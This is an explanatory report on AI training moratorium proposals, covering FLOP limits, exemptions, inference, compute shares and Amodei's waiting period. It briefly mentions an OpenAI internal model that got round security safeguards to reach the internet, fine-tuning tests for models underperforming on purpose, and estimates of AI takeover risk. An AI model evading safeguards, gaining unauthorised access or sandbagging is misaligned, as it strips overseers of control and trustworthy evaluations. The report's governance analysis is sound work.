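# What a Moratorium on Frontier AI Training Would Still Allow: Permitted Activities and Exemptions

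## What is a training moratorium, and why would it need exemptions?

A training moratorium is a temporary or open-ended ban on training artificial intelligence models above a stated limit. Its supporters aim it at the frontier, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which can write, program, analyse data and do many other kinds of intellectual work. They fear that companies will soon build systems that nobody can control. By itself, the ban would not affect existing models, small models, or research that needs no large training run. Whoever drafts the ban chooses how much of this to leave unrestricted, and on what terms.

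### How developers make and run a model

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Software sets these numbers in a computation called a training run. It feeds the network examples, measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

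The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of an AI model into stages. In pre-training, the developer passes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through a neural network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. The developer may train it further on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good answers. Post-training usually takes less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour.

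Once a model is trained, its parameters can stay fixed. Running it without changing them is called inference, which is how a chatbot produces each reply. Training and inference largely use the same hardware. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Over that year, roughly half of OpenAI's computing went to research and training, and half to serving around a billion users. A government that stopped training by switching off the chips would therefore also cut off those users.

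Anyone who wants to write a limit into law needs units. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. Speed is a different quantity. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, separate the FLOP that go into a run from the FLOP per second that a chip or a cluster can deliver, a cluster being a set of chips that work together on one job. An H100 delivers about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at a precision common in training. Analysts use it as a yardstick, so a cluster of any make with a thousand times that speed counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents. The two quantities fit together simply:

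total FLOP = number of chips × speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × time in seconds

A large training run takes either a large cluster or many years. The largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. If chips reach 40 percent of their top speed, a fair working assumption, 100,000 H100s would need a little under five months for a run of that size. Sixteen H100s would need about five years for a run one five-hundredth that size (10²⁴ FLOP).

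### Why proposals limit the size of training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (2025), contains the most detailed draft treaty of its kind. The MIRI agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and notes that such agreements rely largely on controlling hardware.

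Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law that would ban dangerous ability directly by barring "super-intelligent" models whose powers exceed those of humans, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. To enforce such a law, a regulator would have to forecast a model's abilities before the training run or test the model after it already exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the failures that nobody has thought to test for. A FLOP count is objective, and a developer has to plan for it in advance, so an authority can step in before the model exists. Frontier training also needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are easier to find than software.

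FLOP is still only a proxy for danger, and the same amount of computing produces more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and a fixed limit would allow stronger models every year. The MIRI agreement would therefore restrict some research as well, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the limit regularly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A ban that counted only pre-training would therefore miss a growing share of progress.

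A FLOP limit also applies regardless of subject matter. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on protein sequences breaks it just as a run of the same size on internet text does, though few people who want a moratorium are worried about the protein run. Much of the demand for exemptions comes from cases like this.

### Permitted activities and exemptions

The phrase "what the ban allows" tends to cover both permitted activities and exemptions, which are different. A permitted activity is one the ban doesn't cover, so nobody has to ask for permission. An exemption is permission, given by rule or by decision, to do something the ban would otherwise forbid.

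A hospital that uses an existing chatbot to draft discharge letters is running inference, which a ban on training does not cover. The hospital does not have to apply for permission, so it can keep using the chatbot even if the treaty's governing body is deadlocked for a year. Anyone who wants to stop it has to change the treaty. The company that runs the chips may well have to show an inspector that they are used only for inference, but it does not need permission to use them that way.

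A laboratory might want to train a large protein model, at three times the limit, to help design new drugs. Its purpose may be as good as the hospital's, but the run is forbidden until someone approves it, so in this case a deadlock prevents the run. The laboratory must describe its data, method and chips. The authority must judge whether the model would be confined to proteins, and a verifier must then check that the chips are doing the work the laboratory declared.

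A protein model can reasonably be called either narrow or general-purpose. It is narrow in the sense that it serves one field, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, two well-known biological models, as general-purpose AI because models of this type adapt to many tasks, from predicting how proteins interact to designing peptides. Whether the laboratory's run is allowed could depend on which usage the drafters had in mind.

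Drafters can move an activity from one category to the other. If they wrote the ban to cover only general-purpose models, training on proteins would become a permitted activity, and the laboratory could start without applying for an exemption. But an inspector who later found a large cluster running would still have to determine whether the operator was training only on proteins, as it claimed. Under an exemption, the laboratory would have to make that case before the run. Some arrangements fall in between. Just below the MIRI agreement's limit, for example, training is lawful but still needs approval and monitoring.

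Permitting inference also assumes that the halt comes before anyone has trained a model whose mere use could cause a catastrophe, as Scher and colleagues intend. Once such a model exists, they write, governments would have to control its use as well as further training.

### Reasons to leave things out, and a reason for caution

The most obvious reason for exemptions is to keep the benefits of AI. An early critique, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, named drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and education among the fields where a halt would delay gains. Exemptions can protect what existing models already do, and the MIRI agreement explicitly allows specific applications such as self-driving cars. But exemptions can't replace the benefits a stronger general model would have brought, and Scher and colleagues concede that their plan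 gives up beneficial capabilities.

A moratorium would also need exemptions for safety research, because the extra time it provides is of little use if nobody may study how models go wrong. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one condition for lifting the ban, a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) with years of success behind it, and that research requires models to work on. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, does not support a halt, but he agrees with those who do that models are needed for this research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes today's models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what makes AI go well or badly.

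Exemptions also make governments more willing to sign, because they have less to give up. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable ways to verify what chips are doing raise the political will for an agreement by letting permitted work continue. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running, partly to make an agreement politically viable. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement could then move quickly, because it would still have the hardware. If the parties had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, the same country might need a decade or more.

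However, a moratorium is easiest to check when it has no exceptions. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the complete shutdown of a data centre as the last resort that stays reliable when monitoring leaves doubt, and an inspector can confirm fairly easily that the power is off. Each permitted activity replaces this check with a harder one. Someone has to define the activity in words that a determined company's lawyers cannot stretch, check it chip by chip if need be, and explain to the next applicant why proteins qualify and new materials do not. A party that wanted to cheat could also use a licence for biology to explain why it owns a large cluster. Even if a protein model is harmless, the rule that permits it may make the moratorium harder to enforce.

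### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 31,000 people have signed. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and added that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explained that products already on the market could stay there and that total training computation could serve as the measure of "more powerful". Critics wanted to know exactly what would stop. A critique published by Brookings raised the questions of what size would count, by which metric, who would measure it, and whether the ban would cover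 techniques that make small systems as strong as large ones. It also argued that data and computing power have an "essentially limitless list" of uses that no moratorium would forbid. People who sympathised with a moratorium asked whether it should cover plug-ins or the open release of models, and how a developer could show that a new system posed little risk. There was less dispute that current systems, academic work with them, and safety research that built nothing dangerous would continue.

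Three years later, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a halt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described how the cause had spread from sceptics and academics to company founders and chief scientists. Fortune (2026) reported that by September there were more than 1,300 signatories, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents with their own models. That month Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. He wrote that the 2023 proposal had made little sense, because the models of the time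 were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, and that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him, while a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the call fearmongering, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still held that stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

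## What do the published proposals allow?

Five detailed plans fall between a complete halt and the speed limits that Amodei favours, and most would allow a good deal of AI activity to continue. Two are draft treaties: the MIRI agreement, and an earlier, much shorter text by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that proposes a global cap on the computing used to build AI. A third comes from the campaign group PauseAI (2024). The other two come from the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit. *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", a scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at everything) until 2040. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that the US government could impose on American companies by itself.

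### The MIRI agreement's limits

Scher and colleagues sort training runs by size. Developers would need no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, and nobody would monitor them. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach that threshold, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed it by accident.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and larger runs are illegal. To get approval, the developer's government must report the run in advance to the treaty's technical body, with all the code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors for the US and for China must then both approve the run in writing at the site. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

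Models that existed before the agreement have a lower limit. Any further training on them counts as post-training, which is illegal above 10²³ FLOP. Without this rule, a company could take a model that had used hundreds of times the legal limit and train it with almost 10²⁴ FLOP more. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these had open weights, so governments could not stop people from running them but could still prevent large changes to them. The treaty's wording goes slightly further, defining post-training as any training after a model's first, so the lower limit would also apply to new, lawful models.

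The rule would stop very large post-training runs but leave ordinary customisation unaffected. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A hospital that fine-tuned an open-weight model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its own records would use about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the point where approval begins. The hospital would reach the post-training limit only at about 240 billion tokens.

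Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it is slightly below what developers were using near the frontier in mid-2025 (the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴), and because they wanted a buffer in case methods improved. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change would last only thirty days unless the US and China both agreed to it. Permission to train small models is therefore less secure than permission to run finished ones, which has no FLOP limit. However, any cluster faster than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor.

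### The exemption clause

Article IV(4) lets the technical body "authorize specific carveouts" for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General", who heads the body. A carve-out can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight, or give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP "a presumption of approval", so that they go ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop them. The US and China can each veto any carve-out.

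This clause gives the Director-General wide discretion. It sets no maximum size for an exempt run, includes no test of what is safe, and does not require the model to be narrow. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the clause as covering specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes, but under the article itself the Director-General could approve a general-purpose medical assistant. Nobody has a right to an exemption, however good the cause. The draft leaves mostly open how the technical body would decide in practice.

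The list includes safety evaluations. Testing a finished model is mostly inference, but some tests involve training. Lifland and colleagues, for example, suggest fine-tuning a model on AI research tasks to find out whether it has been underperforming on purpose.

The laboratory whose protein model needs three times the limit would need permission under this clause. If it trained without permission, Article II would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence, as with any unauthorised development beyond the limits. Even with permission, the laboratory would apparently have to keep to the approved list of techniques, which applies to every run above 10²² FLOP. This could constrain biologists who need a method that developers of language models don't use.

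The clause is also hard to reconcile with the limit on post-training. Suppose a group of hospitals wanted to use 3 × 10²³ FLOP to adapt an old general-purpose model to medicine. The run would use three times the compute allowed for post-training but less than 10²⁴ FLOP, a range where a carve-out offers only a presumption of approval. It is unclear whether that presumption would lift the ban.

A separate provision, Article VIII, restricts research into stronger AI methods and faster chips. MIRI explains that it explicitly permits research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, but that research would still have to obey the training limits.

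### Bans on use, and bans on general models only

The Miotti–Wasil treaty uses the same figure of 10²⁴ FLOP but allows far less. States would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above it. The treaty exempts no purpose and does not protect existing models. Read literally, it would outlaw the use of all the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted, and the hospital that drafts its discharge letters with a chatbot would have to switch to something much weaker. Developers and users of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits. The parties would review the limit every year and might avoid the harshest results by agreeing to raise it.

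The two treaties also count compute differently. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers and give no rule for converting operations in the shorter formats that developers mostly use. Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations, or use the raw total if it is higher, which makes it harder to dispute whether a training run was legal.

PauseAI would instead ban only the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, until somebody can guarantee their safety. Training narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, is a permitted activity, so the proposal exempts no purpose. The protein laboratory could go ahead if everyone agreed that its model was narrow. A general model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has over a trillion parameters, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. GPT-4 itself would be over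 the FLOP threshold, since MIRI identifies it as the first model above 10²⁵.

Narrow models could still face restrictions, however. PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, perhaps a billion parameters, and does not limit this requirement to general systems. Many scientific models are larger than that. A further proposal, to ban training on copyrighted material, also makes no exception for narrow models. A laboratory outside the main ban could therefore still need approval for its training run and permission from the publishers of its data.

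### Slowing frontier work instead of banning it

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let companies continue training frontier models, slowly and in public view, after a first stage that is close to a moratorium. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 2026) explains that the plan would at first check that chips only run permitted models, and would move to verified training later. During the first stage, the monitored chips could not be used for fine-tuning, for biology, or for safety work that requires training. The plan would then allow training in general again, whereas the MIRI agreement would make exceptions one purpose at a time.

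Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan that would require companies to make all their AI research public once training resumes, but would let data centres that serve customers keep their work private. Only licensed buyers could get chips, and the US and China would audit the supply together. Dozens of companies around the world would then catch up with the frontier. Plan A would therefore end with more organisations training frontier models than now, although each would advance more slowly.

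The first option Lifland and colleagues describe is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing for external inference, meaning work for customers. During the pause, a frontier company could not train even a tiny model for safety research. Lifland and colleagues regard this as a stopgap and would replace it with minimum shares of computing, for example at least 70 percent for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else.

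The shares put no limit on the size of a run. Five percent of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would be 85,000, which would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40 percent of top speed. A single run using all of this would be a thousand times the MIRI agreement's limit and twice the size of Grok 4's. In practice the largest run would be smaller, because the 5 percent would also have to cover experiments and the AI systems that help researchers, but it would still far exceed what the MIRI agreement allows without an exemption.

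A frontier company could use its 5 percent to train a protein model without explaining why. Universities would not face these rules. The few exceptions that remain mostly concern secrecy. Safety researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold details from publication, such as code that would reveal how a frontier model is built. Another option would bar companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from this ban, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to game.

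In the ideal regime that Lifland and colleagues describe, outside assessors would estimate the existential risk that each company creates, and the government would cap it at a level such as 1 percent a month. A company could do anything that kept its risk below the cap, so the regime has no list of activities. Lifland and colleagues admit that it depends on competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies, and that a government could abuse it more easily than a simple rule about computing.

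Later proposals from the same circle continue to focus on shares of computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts work on stronger AI from 66 to 20 percent of its computing and uses 51 percent to serve customers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would first have auditors check companies' reports on how they use computing. The think tank IFP would encourage companies to move resources towards inference and new applications only once automated AI research crossed a risk threshold.

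### The proposals side by side

In this table, "silent" means that a text has no provision on the point.

| Activity | MIRI agreement | Miotti–Wasil treaty | PauseAI | Plan A | Lifland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | Permitted; large clusters monitored | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP; safeguards from 10²¹ | Deployments need approval; silent on models already in use | Permitted from the start | Required: 70% of computing, or 100% in a pause |
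| Fine-tuning | Free below 10²² FLOP; illegal above 10²³ | No separate rule | No separate rule | Stops at first, then resumes under verification | Within the company's shares; none in a pause |
| Narrow models | Same limits; exemption possible | Same limits; no exemption | Outside the ban; large runs may need approval | Summary of the deal silent | No separate rule; applies to frontier companies only |
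| Safety research | Same limits; exemption possible for evaluations | A task for the new agency; no exemption | No exemption | Continues in public | At least 25% of computing, mostly published; none in a pause |
| Military use | Training limits bind governments; otherwise silent | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP | Silent | Summary of the deal silent | Silent in all four options |
| Joint laboratory | Only as a possible condition for lifting the ban | Agency studies powerful systems; silent on whether it may train them | Silent | Many companies instead of one project | Silent in all four options |

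The row on military use is nearly empty, although governments would probably ask about it first. Only Miotti and Wasil mention the armed forces, and they allow the military nothing above the limit. Unless the MIRI agreement included an exemption, an army could not train a larger model than anyone else, but it could keep using the models it has. The proposals also make little allowance for a joint laboratory. Miotti and Wasil task their agency with learning how to control very powerful systems, but they do not exempt it from a ban that covers even possession.

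### Two designs, and the beliefs behind them

The MIRI agreement bans training runs above a set size but exempts some based on their purpose, so somebody has to approve harmless runs case by case. The AI Futures Project would limit the speed of frontier work or its share of computing, so a company can choose its own projects and needs few exemptions. PauseAI falls between the two, with a ban on general models and licences for much of the rest. Miotti and Wasil accept the drawbacks of a size limit with no exemptions.

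Rationing still leaves room for disputes about the purpose of a company's work. A company that has to limit its work on stronger AI will want to classify as much as possible as something else, and Dean and Larsen devote a supplement to where to draw that line. Lifland and colleagues try to avoid the problem by requiring publication. A company that used its safety share to build stronger models would pay the full cost and hand the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat this way. They acknowledge that companies may then keep their best methods out of safety research, which would make the research less useful.

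These designs follow from different beliefs about where the danger lies. Miotti and Wasil compare the risks of AI to those of nuclear war, and they include human misuse among those risks. On that view a powerful model is dangerous no matter who has it, which explains why they would ban possession. PauseAI locates the danger in general systems, so it can leave narrow ones alone. It thinks aligning general systems may be impossible, in which case the ban would be permanent.

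The disagreement between MIRI and the AI Futures Project is harder to see, because both think the danger is extreme. Scher and colleagues start from the argument that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, and add that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. In an example by Lifland and colleagues, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed and at around 40 percent under the proposed regime. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

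The main disagreement is whether stronger models would help make AI safe. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because early human-level systems may be unable to solve the alignment problem quickly and more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. They also argue that nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous, so the limit has to be low and every exception needs an official's approval. Lifland and colleagues expect smarter models to be useful for both alignment and governance, so they would rather slow progress later, when such models exist. They criticise their own fixed shares for slowing it mostly at the earlier, less dangerous stage.

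Plan A also warns about what could happen if an international agreement collapses. Computing power that had built up without being used for stronger models would then be "dry tinder" for a very fast advance. Plan A therefore proposes mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement to destroy computing power if the agreement fails. Scher and colleagues also leave existing chips in place, but rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement.

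## Could existing models stay in use?

Of the five plans, only the Miotti–Wasil treaty would clearly outlaw running models already in use. The others mostly leave inference alone, and one requires more of it. Part of the reason is political, since hospitals and companies have built services on today's models. Existing law may be another reason. The EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk from any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither threshold puts any obligation on inference, so a drafter who borrows from existing law will end up regulating training.

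Inspectors would also be unable to find people who broke a ban on using existing open-weight models. The parameters of such a model are a file, which anyone who has it can copy and run offline on suitable hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model of 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. Nobody can recall the copies, even if the developer deletes the original. Developers also keep compressing abilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer machines.

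### Withdrawing a model already in use

The developer of a hosted model keeps the parameters on servers it controls and can stop answering customers' requests. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Amir, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that the vulnerability behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems.

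The episode shows that a government can end the use of a hosted model, although Amir treats it as evidence that the world can no longer pause AI. The order was blunt, because every customer lost the models while the same weakness stayed available elsewhere. Such a power works only on hosted models, because their developers can already monitor and refuse requests, which nobody can do for open-weight models. A moratorium could therefore reasonably let a company run a finished model but not publish its weights, since only publication is irreversible.

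### Models finished but not released

When a ban starts, companies will have models that the public has never used. Anthropic, for example, has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests), according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

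A ban that covers only training would let a company release a model the next day if it had already finished training it. The public would then see AI improve after the halt, and companies would have a strong reason to rush their training runs to completion before the deadline. PauseAI's requirement that deployments get approval would cover these models. So would Amodei's proposal that government be able to block internal deployments as well as commercial releases. A treaty could also protect only models that were on the market by a certain date and require an exemption for anything newer. The drawback is that a company might have to shelve its best tool for defence. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems this year, and that its own models did much of the finding.

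"Finished" also needs a definition, because developers save copies of a model during training, and a company halfway through a run could declare the latest copy complete. Under the MIRI agreement, a company with a base model that has only been through pre-training could use at most 10²³ FLOP to refine it. That is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens if the model uses a trillion parameters for each token. The limit would include any training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

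### Repairs and small updates

Developers discover some of a model's faults only once it is in use, and they usually fix them with a little more training. A size limit leaves room for this. Training the same trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of corrected examples would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount at which the MIRI agreement begins to require approval. But a company could make many such updates, which together could produce a better model, so drafters would have to decide whether to count the updates separately or together.

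An inference-only rule is stricter. In the first stage of Plan A, an operator who found that a model gave dangerous advice could not fine-tune it, and would have to change its instructions, filter its answers or withdraw it. Filters are often trained models themselves, so if the ban covered their training too, the operator could not update them when users found ways around them. A narrow allowance for repairs would avoid this, provided the operator had to show inspectors what it had changed.

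### New tools for an unchanged model

A model can become more capable without any change to its parameters. One method is to run it many times on the same problem. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a computer can recognise a correct answer, then 50 attempts have about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of producing at least one. Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, or put it inside software (often called scaffolding) that gives it tools, a memory and a way to check its work.

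Ansari argues that these methods have broken the link between training compute and ability at the frontier. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴, the MIRI agreement's limit, in a model that makes up the difference during use. Repeated attempts help much less when good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. Still, permission to run today's models would also cover whatever people manage to build around them.

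Scher and colleagues call the trend towards using more computing power when models are run, known as inference, an early sign that their assumptions may be changing. They warn that a method that made much better use of inference could appear with little notice. The agreement's main defence against this is its restriction on research into stronger AI methods. But they justify that restriction mostly by pointing to advances in training, and a company could argue that a better set of tools is an ordinary software product. Closing this gap would require regulating a great deal of ordinary programming.

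### When existing models do AI research

Scher and colleagues would permit inference on existing models because, as of August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that inference alone could advance superintelligence. They would extend controls to inference if a model could substantially automate AI development, because using it could produce more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Those controls would require more invasive measures.

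AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. The volume of code is a weak guide to progress, though, because the number of ideas doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has better evidence. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts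 for about 80 percent of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

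Other evidence suggests the same. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and Google DeepMind has credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin reports.

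None of this proves that today's models could reach superintelligence under a training ban. METR measured the acceleration at a company that was free to train new models, where a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Under a moratorium, researchers would keep the help of existing models but would not get stronger ones, and they could test new ideas only in small runs.

AI would still give a constant boost to the search for better methods, which would weaken a fixed FLOP limit sooner. METR did not measure this effect, but if AI doubled the speed of that research, the computing needed for a given ability would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold, and the limit would weaken as much in two and a half years as it otherwise would in five. This evidence makes the case for letting a frontier laboratory use its best model on AI research much weaker than it was in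 August 2025, though the case for letting a hospital use its chatbot still holds.

### Amodei's waiting period

A government could respond by restricting that one use. Amodei proposed a rule of this kind, a speed limit, in November 2026 as one of five principles for a US law. In the passage, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. He thinks that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

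He separates the two with a waiting period. When a company finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, nobody could use it to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. If a company finished a new model on 1 March, for example, a 60-day wait would mean its researchers kept working with the old model until the end of April. The company could meanwhile sell the new model to customers, if no other rule prevented it.

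Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls the arrangement an experiment and says the period may get longer. The Straits Times read the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors as well as address safety concerns.

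Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. Dozens of technical staff have moved from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

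The waiting period would have to change to work under a moratorium. It starts when a company finishes a new model, and a moratorium would prevent new frontier models. The wait for the last model before the ban would end after two or three months, and the company could then use that model for AI research for the rest of the ban. A moratorium would need a rule about which models may be used for AI research, and that rule would have to be permanent or at least last as long as the ban.

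### How much time the waits would buy

Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one. He models a wait of 60 to 90 days, on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pause in pre-training would add only two or three days of delay because the rest of the company's research would continue, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

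Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar results for superintelligence. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would not provide that much time.

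In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that waiting 14 days per model generation would add up to 84 days, assuming that six more generations separate us from the point of no return and that nothing improves during each wait. Häggström considers both assumptions favourable to Amodei and still finds the result hopelessly inadequate. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

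### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics doubt Amodei's motive. One concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who stands to benefit most from the rules he proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related worry about the September essay, arguing that Anthropic's chief executive was the wrong person to set the pace for everyone else because the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

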